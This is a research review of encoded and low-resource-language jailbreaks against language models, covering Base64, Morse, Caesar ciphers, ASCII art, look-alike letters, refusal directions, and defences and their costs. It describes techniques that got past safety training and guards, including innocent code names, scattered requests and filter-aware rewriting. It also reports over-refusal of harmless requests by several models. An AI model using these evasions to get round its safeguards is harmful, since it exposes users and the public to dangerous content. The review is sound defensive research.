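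A model could also read an encoding well and still refuse, so the study's data include exceptions to its title's claim that GPT-4 was "too smart to be safe." Anthropic's Claude 2 gave valid responses to 96% of the requests in ASCII codes, and none were unsafe. When the requests were in Chinese and written as Unicode numbers, GPT-4 understood more of them than GPT-3.5 Turbo did but gave fewer unsafe responses, 10.7% against 26.6%.

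Yuan and colleagues also made up a cipher by matching letters at random, so it could not have appeared in any pretraining text. The models could not use it even when given more than ten examples. This suggests that they had learned the other ciphers in pretraining and could not pick up a new one from its rules alone. However, the researchers cite later work in which models did follow invented codes that replaced whole words.

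### Low-resource languages

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. They tested only the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They translated its replies back into English and labelled them by hand, using the same three categories as Wei and colleagues. The table shows the low-resource languages and some of the others.

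| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (untranslated) | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Ukrainian | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| Thai | 10% | 86% | 4% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

GPT-4 answered fewer requests in Hmong than in Scots Gaelic because it responded unclearly to two thirds of the Hmong requests. It refused only 5% of them. Some unclear replies repeated phrases or made no sense, and in others GPT-4 misunderstood the request, for instance by mistaking a computer script for the script of a play. Yong and colleagues noticed that even the clear answers were less detailed than those another jailbreak had obtained in English. They did not measure the difference, but it fits the prediction that disguising a request makes the answer less useful.

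At least one of the four low-resource languages worked for 79% of the requests. If success in each language had been independent, the figure would have been about 84%. The two figures are close, so a request that failed in one language had a fair chance of working in another.

Yong and colleagues also tried Base64 on the same 520 requests, and GPT-4 answered only one. In the spring, Wei and colleagues had got answers to about a third of their Base64 requests, and Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained against the encoding since then. The two sets of requests differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. GPT-4 answered five of the 520 in plain English, so Base64 did slightly worse than no disguise. Spammers' "V1agra" also ended up doing worse than the plain spelling, but with Base64 the change took only months.

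Yuan and colleagues got many unsafe answers in Morse and Caesar from the same June version of GPT-4. If OpenAI did fix Base64, the fix did not cover other simple ciphers. Yong and colleagues sent no harmless requests in Base64, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 had learned to recognise harmful requests in that format or just to refuse every request in it.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, found a similar gap with other languages, using GPT-4 as both subject and judge. Excluding irrelevant replies, between 25% and 38% of its responses in nine low-resource languages were harmful, compared with at most 2% in nine languages with plenty of training text. It also gave relevant replies less often in the low-resource languages, between 65% and 82% of the time. GPT-4 was thus least safe in languages it understood imperfectly but well enough to answer.

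### ASCII art

ASCII art is harder to fit into this pattern. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) first tested how well models could read it. GPT-4 did best but identified only 25% of 8,424 single letters and digits. It got 3% of sequences of two to four characters completely right.

The researchers then tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 with harmful requests written partly in ASCII art. They used 50 requests from one collection and 110 from another. GPT-4 rated each response for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. On the set of 50, the average success rate was 52%, compared with 1% for plain requests. The 52% fell to 36% when the researchers used a single style of lettering.

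Although the models read the letters poorly, the method worked because most of each request was still in plain English and a model could often guess the missing part from context. Spam recipients guess smudged words in the same way. Legibility still mattered. When Jiang and colleagues arranged the letters vertically, which they think made them harder to read, the average success rate fell from 52% to 31%.

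GPT-3.5 read single characters about half as well as GPT-4, but the attack succeeded against it 78% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4. GPT-4 refused only 2% of the requests, but fewer than a third of its responses got the top rating for harm, so counting only refusals would have made it look almost defenceless.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to read ASCII art, which raised its accuracy on single characters from 10% to 72%. The share of responses with the top harm rating then fell from 72% to 64%. That is only four fewer responses across 50 requests, but it suggests that a model can get better at reading ASCII art without becoming less safe.

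### How ability changed exposure

Base64, Morse code and the Caesar cipher became useful to attackers only when a model could read them. OpenAI announced GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 within two weeks of each other in March 2023, but GPT-4 could follow encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand. This ability opened gaps in safety training that OpenAI had not needed to close before.

Spam had to stay readable to people, which put a fixed limit on how far spammers could disguise it. The limit on encoded requests is what the chatbot can understand, so it changes with each new model, and developers can't test an encoding properly until they have a model that understands it.

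Greater ability also made models safer against some attacks. The role-play methods that Wei and colleagues took from a public website worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo for 66% to 97% of requests and on GPT-4 for 0% to 75%. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for prohibited content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 was thus safer with ordinary language but less safe with ciphers, because the weaker model's inability to read them had protected it. Claude 2's results with ASCII codes show that a model could read a format and still respond safely to requests written in it.

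*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports tests in which none of the open models could decode ROT13, and the smallest could not decode Base64 either. Two larger models could decode Base64, and about a fifth of their responses to 150 harmful requests in that encoding scored above a low threshold for harm. Small open models in 2026 could therefore still be in the same position as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a result for one model is weak evidence about a model of a different size.

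### Whether refusal is tied to familiar formats

The evidence on languages goes against two predictions of the simplest version of mismatched generalisation, in which a model answers an encoded request because its safety training never included that format. The predictions are that refusals will be rare in every unfamiliar format, and that adding examples in the format to safety training will solve the problem.

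*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that models trained on English examples to prefer harmless text to toxic text also became less toxic in other languages, without preference training in those languages. The effect was stronger for languages that a model represented similarly to English. The result shows that safety training can affect formats it never included, although the study covered only languages with a moderate or large amount of training text and measured toxicity, not refusal of requests.

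Shen and colleagues tried the opposite experiment and added safety training in low-resource languages. They translated the same training examples into several languages and trained a small version of Llama 2 on them. Training it to imitate good answers cut harmful responses from 77% to 57% in high-resource languages, but only from 80% to 71% in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning cut the low-resource rate only from 80% to 78%. Even after seeing the format in safety training, the model did not refuse much more often. Shen and colleagues blame pretraining, which had included too little text in these languages for the model to understand them well.

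Research on the inside of models helps to explain both results. As a model processes a prompt, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a direction, *r*, in the space of a model's possible activations. When researchers removed this direction from the activations, the model largely stopped refusing, and when they added it, the model refused harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga.

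If each language needed its own safety training, each should have its own refusal direction. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 14 languages and found that the directions were nearly parallel. Removing the English direction made refusals fall sharply in the other languages too, and removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had about the same effect.

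Yet the same models often failed to refuse in some languages. Llama 3.1 complied with 2% of harmful requests in English and 83% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues trace such failures to the step before refusal, in which the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In English, the activations for the two kinds of request formed clearly separate groups. In other languages the groups were closer together, and the harmful requests that the model complied with lay between them. When the researchers shifted the activations for those requests towards the activations for requests the model had refused, it refused nearly all of them. One of their measures fits this explanation less well, since it showed Llama 3.1 separating the groups better in Yoruba than in German, even though the model was much safer in German.

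Wang and colleagues included only one clearly low-resource language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three more and tested them on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model complied with before and after Ivanova added the English refusal direction. It also gives a score for how well the model separated harmful from harmless requests, where higher is better.

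| Language | Complied | Complied with English direction added | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.065 |

Results in Belarusian were much like those in English. In Bashkir and Tajik, the English direction stopped about half of the harmful answers, and directions taken from those two languages had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. The shared direction therefore worked worst where the model refused least. But activating the English direction still made the model refuse many requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so much of its failure in those languages was a failure to recognise harm.

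Early spam filters had to learn each misspelling separately, whereas a model that gets better at recognising harm in an unfamiliar language may be able to use a refusal mechanism it already has. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that developers would first have to improve the model's general knowledge of the language, which is much more work than adding safety examples.

There is less evidence for ciphers, and all the studies of activations used open models, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of GPT-4 or Claude. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with a small Llama model and five ciphers. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect harm in plain text. On ciphers that the model could not read, the probe scored a harmful exchange above a harmless one about 60% of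 the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the researchers trained the model to read the ciphers, the same probe did so nearly 99% of the time, almost as often as on plain text.

A model that can read a cipher may therefore represent the harm in an encoded request much as it would in plain English. If GPT-4 did this too, it recognised the harm when it gave unsafe answers in Morse and Caesar, but that recognition was only weakly linked to refusing. The probe experiment cannot settle this because it measured what the model represented, not whether it refused.

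## 2024 to 2026: defences against encoded requests and what they cost

A chatbot may answer a harmful encoded request because it fails to detect the harm, or because it detects it and answers anyway. Developers have tried to correct both faults through training, and have also added guards. These defences require computing power, time or staff, and most block some harmless requests.

### Safety training in more languages

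One defence is to add examples of whatever safety training lacks, but when Shen and colleagues tried this with low-resource languages, harmful responses fell by at most nine percentage points. Good safety examples are also hard to obtain in many languages, according to *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models. Researchers have often translated English examples instead, but the translated prompts still refer to the people and institutions of English-speaking countries.

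*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes templates with slots for the names of local groups, institutions or events. The same template can produce harmful and harmless prompts, depending on what fills the slots. Prompts with local content exposed failures that translated prompts did not.

The tests also show that safety training is still uneven. On one set of harmful requests, attacks on the open model Olmo never succeeded in English but succeeded 13.7% of the time after translation. Llama failed most often in English, so a model's English results don't predict its results in other languages. Models that refused readily also refused harmless prompts. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B refused between 32% and 45% of the harmless prompts in matched pairs. Only a few models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on one of the tests, resisted attacks without refusing too many harmless prompts.

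Anthropic had a similar problem with formats. *Constitutional Classifiers* mentions preliminary experiments in which the company trained a model on attacks that had succeeded. The improvement did not reliably carry over from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to program code. This was one reason Anthropic turned to guards.

### Reasoning about a written policy

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a different kind of safety training for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers had previously used a written safety policy to judge answers but trained the model only on the answers, so it had to infer the rules. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains how OpenAI taught the model the policy itself.

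OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then shows the model prompts with the relevant parts of the policy, and collects answers in which the reasoning refers to that policy. It filters out poor answers, deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, so the model has to learn the policy's contents and how to apply them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a grader that can see the policy rewards the better answers, and nobody has to write or label answers by hand at any stage.

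This could help with encodings because the model can decode a request before deciding whether to refuse it. OpenAI's example is a ROT13 request that came with instructions designed to make the model comply. In its reasoning, the o1 model normalised the text itself by converting the letters back into English. It then identified the encoding as a probable attempt to get round the policy, worked out which rule applied, and refused.

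OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless prompts that look suspicious. It also reports "strong generalization" to safety situations unlike those in training, but the announcement does not give separate results for ciphers or rarely used languages. One refused ROT13 request shows that the method can work on a cipher, but not how often it does.

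Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, offer some evidence about why reasoning helps. They asked whether models trained in the usual way lack the knowledge to handle unfamiliar attacks or just fail to use it. They had a model produce *N* answers to each prompt and kept the best. If each answer had a hypothetical 30% chance of being safe, eight independent attempts would produce at least one safe answer 94% of the time. If the model had no relevant knowledge, that chance would be close to zero for each answer, and extra attempts would hardly help. Safety improved a great deal as *N* increased, so the models often had the knowledge but did not use it consistently.

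*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* attributes models' weakness against unfamiliar attacks to superficial shortcuts learned in refusal training, which fits Kim and Kim's finding about stock apologies. Training models to reason from written guidelines made them safer against such attacks.

The reasoning takes time and computing for every request. A company that already sells a reasoning model uses much of this anyway, but the added time and computing would be substantial for a service that needs instant answers. The method also can't help if the model decodes the request wrongly or can't read it well enough to see which rule applies.

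### Updating a guard from new attacks

Retraining a leading model takes a long time, so in 2024 Peng and colleagues proposed a faster approach called rapid response, in which developers use a few examples of a new jailbreak to improve their defences against it. *Constitutional Classifiers* recommends supplementing guards with rapid response and with monitoring to find new jailbreaks.

Graham's spam filter learned new misspellings from a few examples. *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak guards, finds that guards based on trained models can also generalise better to new attacks than those based on fixed rules.

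However, the updates have to continue. Piet and colleagues found that a detector trained only once misses more jailbreaks over time. A guard retrained on last month's encodings has an advantage only while attackers keep using those encodings, as was true of Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters.

Finding the first few examples may be the harder part, since attackers have no reason to report their successes. If a company's guard cannot decode the request, the conversation may go unnoticed. Rapid response therefore shortens only the time from discovery to repair.

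### Guards for inputs and outputs

In January 2025, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes how to train classifiers on disguised text before attackers use it. The process starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds. Software then translates or paraphrases them, puts them into the form of known jailbreaks, or combines several of these changes.

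Each altered text keeps the label of the original. Harmless examples are altered too, which should make the guard less likely to classify a text as harmful just because it is disguised. Adding more kinds of alteration generally made the guards more robust. Developers can also cover a new danger by changing the constitution and generating new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

The input guard also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output guard reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the guard stops the answer. It cannot take back what the user has already seen, so its highest estimate so far matters more than its latest one. During training, Anthropic therefore used the score

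*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) *s*ₜ + ω max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ),

where *s*ₜ is the estimate after token *t*. The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1. Using the maximum from the beginning would have made training unstable, because the guard would have learned from only one token in each answer.

An output guard is useful against encodings because it does not have to decode the request. If a user writes in an obscure cipher and the model answers in plain English, the guard can classify the answer like any other. It may also catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent.

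Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, an estimated 183 of whom took part actively. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its dangerous questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported jailbreaks got all ten questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Some participants tried encodings, but the most successful ones mainly reworded the questions in harmless terms or elicited very long answers that scored well with the automatic grader.

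In a sample of the prompts from these attacks, about 14% succeeded against the model's own safety training alone. An input guard reduced that to 2%, and both guards together reduced it to 0.5%. But the prototype would have been useless as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

Anthropic then built a more practical version of the guards to block requests about chemical weapons. In tests that included attacks unlike those in the guards' training, the success rate of jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to under 5%. Across 5,000 real conversations, the guards increased refusals by 19, or 0.38 percentage points. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the average understates the burden on chemists.

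### Decoding before judging

Training guards on many kinds of disguised text is expensive. For a known encoding, it may be simpler to decode the text and give the result to an ordinary guard. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) put a decoding program in front of LlamaGuard, an open guard based on Meta's Llama models. They built the system with Transurban, a toll-road company that wants to keep its customers' messages on its own computers.

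The program first tries to decode a message as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the message is in Zulu and, if so, translates it into English. Otherwise it tries every shift of the Caesar cipher and keeps the version that a language detector identifies as English. Yang and colleagues also retrained LlamaGuard on a tenth of their jailbreak examples, adjusting a number of parameters equal to only about 0.06% of the guard's total.

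They tested the result on 1,879 harmful prompts, each altered by ten known jailbreak methods, three of which were encodings. The table gives the share of encoded prompts that each system blocked.

| Encoding | LlamaGuard alone | With decoding and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

Yang and colleagues also tested decoding and retraining separately. Across all ten methods, LlamaGuard blocked 58% of the prompts with neither, 76% with decoding, 92% with retraining, and 94% with both. If the whole gain from decoding came from the three encodings, decoding would have raised the share of encoded prompts blocked from about 13% to about 75%, closing most of the gap with the 82% blocked in plain English.

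Retraining seems to make decoding almost unnecessary, but all the retraining examples were harmful, so the guard may have learned to block Base64 regardless of content, much as spam filters learned to block odd spellings. The test could not reveal this because its harmless prompts were all in plain English. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless encoded or foreign-language messages could trigger the decoding program, but they did not measure how often that happens.

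The decoding program does not work on encodings that its developers did not anticipate. The guard then has to classify text it can't decode, and such guards have missed nearly all harmful requests in some ciphers. Developers can add a decoder for each new format, which is the same kind of work as adding each new misspelling to SpamAssassin's rules, but they cannot add one in advance for a code that a user makes up. Yang and colleagues did not test unfamiliar encodings, and every jailbreak method in their test had also appeared in the retraining examples.

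A guard could instead block any text that looks strange. One guard in the comparison measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds each token hard to predict from those before it. Encoded text is hard to predict, so the guard's detection rate rose from 16% on plain harmful prompts to 29% on the altered ones. But it also blocked 27% of the harmless prompts, even though its threshold was supposed to keep that figure within 1%. Lee and Ng had the same problem with ordinary email.

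Decoding and retraining increased the share of harmless prompts blocked from 0.13% to 1.12%. Retraining took 58 minutes on two graphics cards. Yang and colleagues did not measure the added delay. Their prototype sent Zulu messages to Google for translation, so a company with strict privacy rules would need to run its own translation software.

### When the answer is disguised too

Checking the output is much less useful if the user gets the model to disguise its answer. A guard can learn to read Base64, but if the request has given innocent names to dangerous things, an answer that uses those names looks harmless to a guard that checks only the output. Anthropic's follow-up work, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports that testers got past the earlier guards this way, and also by scattering a request through a long, harmless text for the model to reassemble.

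These disguises made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions right, but it got 32.3% and 49% with two of the testers' methods, both of which split up the request and disguised the answer. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. The first method therefore removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. Anthropic was concerned that attackers could find other methods that reduced the model's capability less.

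The company's solution was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together. With the answer as context, it can identify what the innocent names stand for, and it has another chance to detect a scattered request when the model begins to reassemble it. It can still fail, because it has to be able to interpret the code.

Anthropic again paid people to attack the guards. It counted a jailbreak as a serious break if it got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 serious breaks in about 695,000 queries to a system with separate input and output guards, and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate guards, testers would find about four serious breaks in that many queries on average, and two or fewer about a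 fifth of the time. The result is promising, but there were too few breaks for it to be conclusive.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the separate guards, so Anthropic looked for savings. It put a less expensive guard in front, which checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the better one. The average cost is then

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the first and second guards and *e* is the share of exchanges passed on. In Anthropic's system, the first guard cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. The total was therefore about 0.43*c*₂, and the first guard accounted for 77% of it. False alarms at the first stage do not affect users, because the second guard makes the final decision.

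The next version replaced the first guard with a probe that reads the protected model's activations. The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate guard would take about 8 billion. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second guard, and the final decision combined both scores.

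A probe may also avoid the problem Wei and colleagues raised with weak guards, because it uses the model's own processing of the text, as in the earlier experiment with five ciphers. Anthropic also found that its probe and its separate guards tended to make different mistakes, so they are more useful together. But the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions.

The finished system needed 3.5% as much computing as the separate guards. If the separate guards still added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the new system would add less than 1%. Testers found one serious break in about 198,000 attempts, and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Specialists outside the paid programme had found such jailbreaks for the previous two-guard version, but only with a lot of effort and automated tools.

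Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, without letting it block anything. It would have blocked 0.05% of requests, including any that were harmful. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% in its 2025 work. But its rebuilt version of the earlier design blocked only 0.073%, so most of the reduction did not come from reading the request and answer together.

### Attacks against whole pipelines

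Xin and colleagues tested seven models with six filters. They counted an attack as successful only if the prompt passed the filter, the model gave a harmful answer, and that answer also passed the filter. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and five small open models, all of them old by 2026.

The researchers first tested the filters on harmful prompts without jailbreaks and on harmless prompts about similar subjects. In the table, precision is the share of blocked prompts that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the filter blocked. The last column gives each filter's average time to check an exchange, measured in a separate test.

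| Filter | Precision | Recall | Harmless prompts blocked | Seconds per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 94% | 77% | 5% | 0.455 |
| LlamaGuard | 94% | 96% | 6% | 0.028 |
| PromptGuard | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |
| InjecGuard | 87% | 46% | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 89% | 98% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3, used as a filter | 88% | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreak method they tried could be detected by at least one filter. PromptGuard weakens this finding because it blocked every harmless prompt as well, so its harm gap was zero if blocking counts as refusal. The finding therefore rests mainly on o3, which let through at most 9% of any attack on any model and usually far less. A company would not know in advance which filter would catch a new attack, and running all six would block every prompt.

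The precision figures also depend on the share of prompts that are harmful, which was half in this test. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, then out of 100,000 requests LlamaGuard would correctly block 96 and wrongly block about 6,000, for a precision of under 2%. But the harmless prompts in this test were deliberately similar to harmful ones, and many of the false positives contained words such as "bomb". Yang and colleagues found that LlamaGuard blocked 0.13% of ordinary harmless instructions. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 130 of the 100,000 requests, and precision would be about 42%.

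One of the attacks hides an encrypted request inside a programming task, so it shows what an output check adds when a filter can't read the input. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Filter | Detected in the input | Detected in the output | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 10% | 59% | 41% |
| LlamaGuard | 39% | 85% | 13% |
| o3 | 97% | 95% | 2% |
| GradSafe | 0% | not applicable | 100% |

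OpenAI's service and LlamaGuard did much better when checking the answers than when checking the requests. The figures for answers may understate how well they did, because they include failed attacks, and a refusal contains nothing for a filter to detect. GradSafe, which checks only the requests, missed every attack. The reasoning model o3 could evidently work out what most of the requests meant, so it gained little from seeing the answers.

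InjecGuard also blocked all of these requests, although it had missed more than half of the plain harmful ones. It was probably reacting to the unusual format. The harmless prompts in the study were ordinary questions, so the results do not show whether InjecGuard would also block harmless programming tasks.

The main tests used attacks that took no account of the filters. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues modified an attack that rewrites a request repeatedly until it works, so that the attacker could see whether each answer had passed OpenAI's moderation service. The success rate against one small model rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter, while the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. This attack used rewording, not encoding, but the result is similar to what Lowd and Meek found when spammers could send test messages. A filter that looks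 strong against a fixed set of attacks may do much worse once attackers can learn from its decisions.

### What the defences cost

Anthropic has sharply reduced the computing its guards need, but the work of finding new attacks and writing new rules or examples continues. The figures below come from different tests and aren't directly comparable.

| Defence | Computing | Delay | Harmless requests blocked | Staff effort |
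|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training in more languages | More training, nothing extra per request | None | Varies widely; 32% to 45% in matched pairs for one strict model | Preparing examples with local content for each language |
| Reasoning about a written policy | Reasoning for every request | The time the model spends reasoning | Fewer than for GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests | Writing and revising the policy |
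| Regular updates to a guard | Retraining, perhaps every week | None | Needs checking after each update | Finding and labelling new attacks |
| Input and output guards (2025) | 23.7% more than the model alone | Small, since the guard checks the answer as the model writes it | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | Writing rules, generating examples and paying testers |
| Decoding with a retrained guard | 58 minutes of retraining, plus decoding and a guard for every request | Not measured | 1.12% of plain prompts, up from 0.13% | Writing a decoder for each new encoding |
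| Exchange classifier with a probe (2026) | 3.5% of the cost of the earlier guards | Small, for the same reason | At most 0.05% of all requests | As for the 2025 guards, plus a probe for each model |
| o3 as a filter | About one cent per exchange | 7.2 seconds | 14% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects | Little, since it needs no special training |

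## 2026: whether refusal follows the request or its appearance

Most tests of encoded jailbreaks send only harmful requests and count the refusals. A 99% refusal rate may mean that the model can read the encoding and recognises the harm in nearly every request. It may also mean that the model refuses almost anything in that format, or that it cannot read the text and gives no useful answer. The harm gap, which compares refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in the same format, helps tell these cases apart.

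Researchers have rarely made this comparison. For *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues read 11 papers on attacks that rewrite requests and two that introduced over-refusal tests. Only one, by Handa and colleagues, reported how often models wrongly rejected harmless encoded requests. Handa's team rewrote 50 harmful requests to make them safe but kept the alarming vocabulary. When these requests were written in one of the five ciphers tested, the open model GPT-OSS-20B wrongly treated 40% of them as unsafe. Without a matching figure for plain text, it is unclear how much the cipher contributed.

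### Look-alike letters

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same subjects, in plain English and with Cyrillic look-alikes in place of many letters. The table gives the percentages of harmful and harmless requests refused, and the harm gap, which is the first percentage minus the second.

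| Model | Plain text | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 92 − 10 = 82 | 99 − 99 = 0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 92 − 11 = 81 | 91 − 30 = 61 |
| Tülu 3 | 95 − 16 = 79 | 93 − 48 = 45 |
| Mistral | 38 − 1 = 37 | 91 − 63 = 28 |

In plain text, Llama and Qwen behaved almost identically. With look-alike letters, Llama refused 99% of harmful requests and Qwen refused 91%, so a test that sent only harmful requests would have rated Llama slightly safer. But Llama also refused 99% of harmless requests, so its refusals no longer depended on whether the request was harmful. Qwen refused 30% of the harmless requests, which is a lot of over-refusal but still far below its rate for harmful ones.

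Mistral's results show how misleading the usual measure, the refusal rate on harmful requests, can be. Writing requests in look-alike letters raised that rate from 38% to 91%, which would suggest a much safer model, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 63%. The fall in Mistral's harm gap is small enough to be chance, unlike the falls for the other three models.

Poor reading explains little of this. When the researchers asked the models to write out the disguised text, each model recovered 88% to 98% of the harmful requests. The models recovered harmless requests at about the same rate, except for Tülu, whose rate was 10 percentage points lower.

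The refusal rates are closer to the share of requests that a model did not help with than to the share it openly declined, because the AI judge that classified the replies also counted a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request or missed the point. Two other AI models checked a sample and classified 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals as replies of this kind. Leaving out replies that repeated the request barely changed the harm gaps for look-alike letters, but the irrelevant replies were still counted.

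Appearance also affects refusal in plain text. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a model refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, compared with 8% of ordinary harmless prompts. The model also refused every harmful prompt that lacked alarming words.

A smaller harm gap does not prove that a model has become worse at recognising harm. Suppose that it recognises a share *q* of harmful requests and always refuses those, and that it refuses any other request in the same format with probability *b*. Its refusal rate on harmful requests is then

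*h* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, so *q* = (*h* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

If *b* is the refusal rate on harmless requests, Qwen's *q* is 0.91 in plain text and 0.87 with look-alike letters. On this simple assumption, Qwen recognised harm nearly as well as in plain text, and its harm gap shrank mainly because it refused more harmless requests. For Llama, *b* is 0.99, so *h* must lie between 0.99 and 1 whatever *q* is. A hundred requests are too few to tell whether Llama still recognised the harm.

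Zhang and colleagues tried to answer this with a probe of the models' activations. They trained it on plain requests and tested it on disguised versions of the same requests. It separated the harmful ones from the harmless ones almost perfectly, but partly by recognising individual requests. On requests it had not seen, it did worse than on plain text, and the researchers withdrew the result. Any experiment that tests a probe on disguised copies of its training texts runs the same risk.

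### The wrapper around the text

As in many jailbreak tests, each disguised request came inside a wrapper, a short text saying that the request was encoded. The model might react to this announcement, to the strange letters or to both. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a third condition that kept the wrapper but put the request in plain English. They reran all three conditions for this comparison, so some harm gaps differ slightly from those above.

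| Model | Plain text | Plain text in the wrapper | Look-alike letters in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 83 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 82 | 80 | 55 |
| Tülu 3 | 80 | 52 | 43 |
| Mistral | 36 | 48 | 27 |

For Llama, the wrapper alone accounted for 67 of the 84 points lost. Even with no letters disguised, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. The wrapper had little effect on Qwen, and nearly all of its loss came from disguising the letters. Tülu behaved more like Llama. The wrapper widened Mistral's harm gap by increasing refusals of harmful requests, but the gap shrank once the letters were disguised.

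Llama's behaviour resembles that of Graham's spam filter, which treated "V1agra" as stronger evidence of spam than "Viagra". Llama may have come to treat a phrase that often accompanies jailbreaks as evidence against the whole request. However, the experiment does not show how Llama came to do this, and a model might reject an announcement of encoding above plain text just because the combination is odd. Nobody tested look-alike letters without the announcement, so a person who pastes in such text without comment might get a much better response from Llama than these figures suggest.

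This also changes what we can conclude from earlier jailbreak results. A researcher who compares plain requests with encoded requests placed in a wrapper may attribute to the encoding a change that the wrapper caused. Yuan and colleagues' cipher tests had a similar problem with the worked examples around each request.

### A second encoding

None of the four models could read Base64, and in several other formats too many replies just repeated the request. Zhang and colleagues found only one other encoding for the comparison that worked on several models, the bold letters that Unicode provides for mathematics. These letters look like ordinary bold type but have their own code points.

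When requests were written in bold letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful ones and 41% of harmless ones, a harm gap of 18 points. It was less inclined to refuse everything in this format, but it failed to refuse at least four times as many harmful requests as in plain text. Tülu refused 44% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones. Qwen did best, refusing 86% and 9%, close to its results in plain text. Mistral could not read the letters, and the judge recorded a refusal for every request, harmful or harmless.

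The same model can thus refuse because of one disguise and be less cautious with another, as Graham's filter treated misspellings it had learned as signs of spam but was less cautious with new ones. The cause may be similar, but the researchers did not know whether either format had appeared in the models' safety training. They also measured only refusals, so some of the answers in bold letters may have been useless. They gave up counting successful attacks because their automatic judge flagged 61% to 70% of replies to harmless plain requests as successful jailbreaks.

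### What further training changed in Tülu 3

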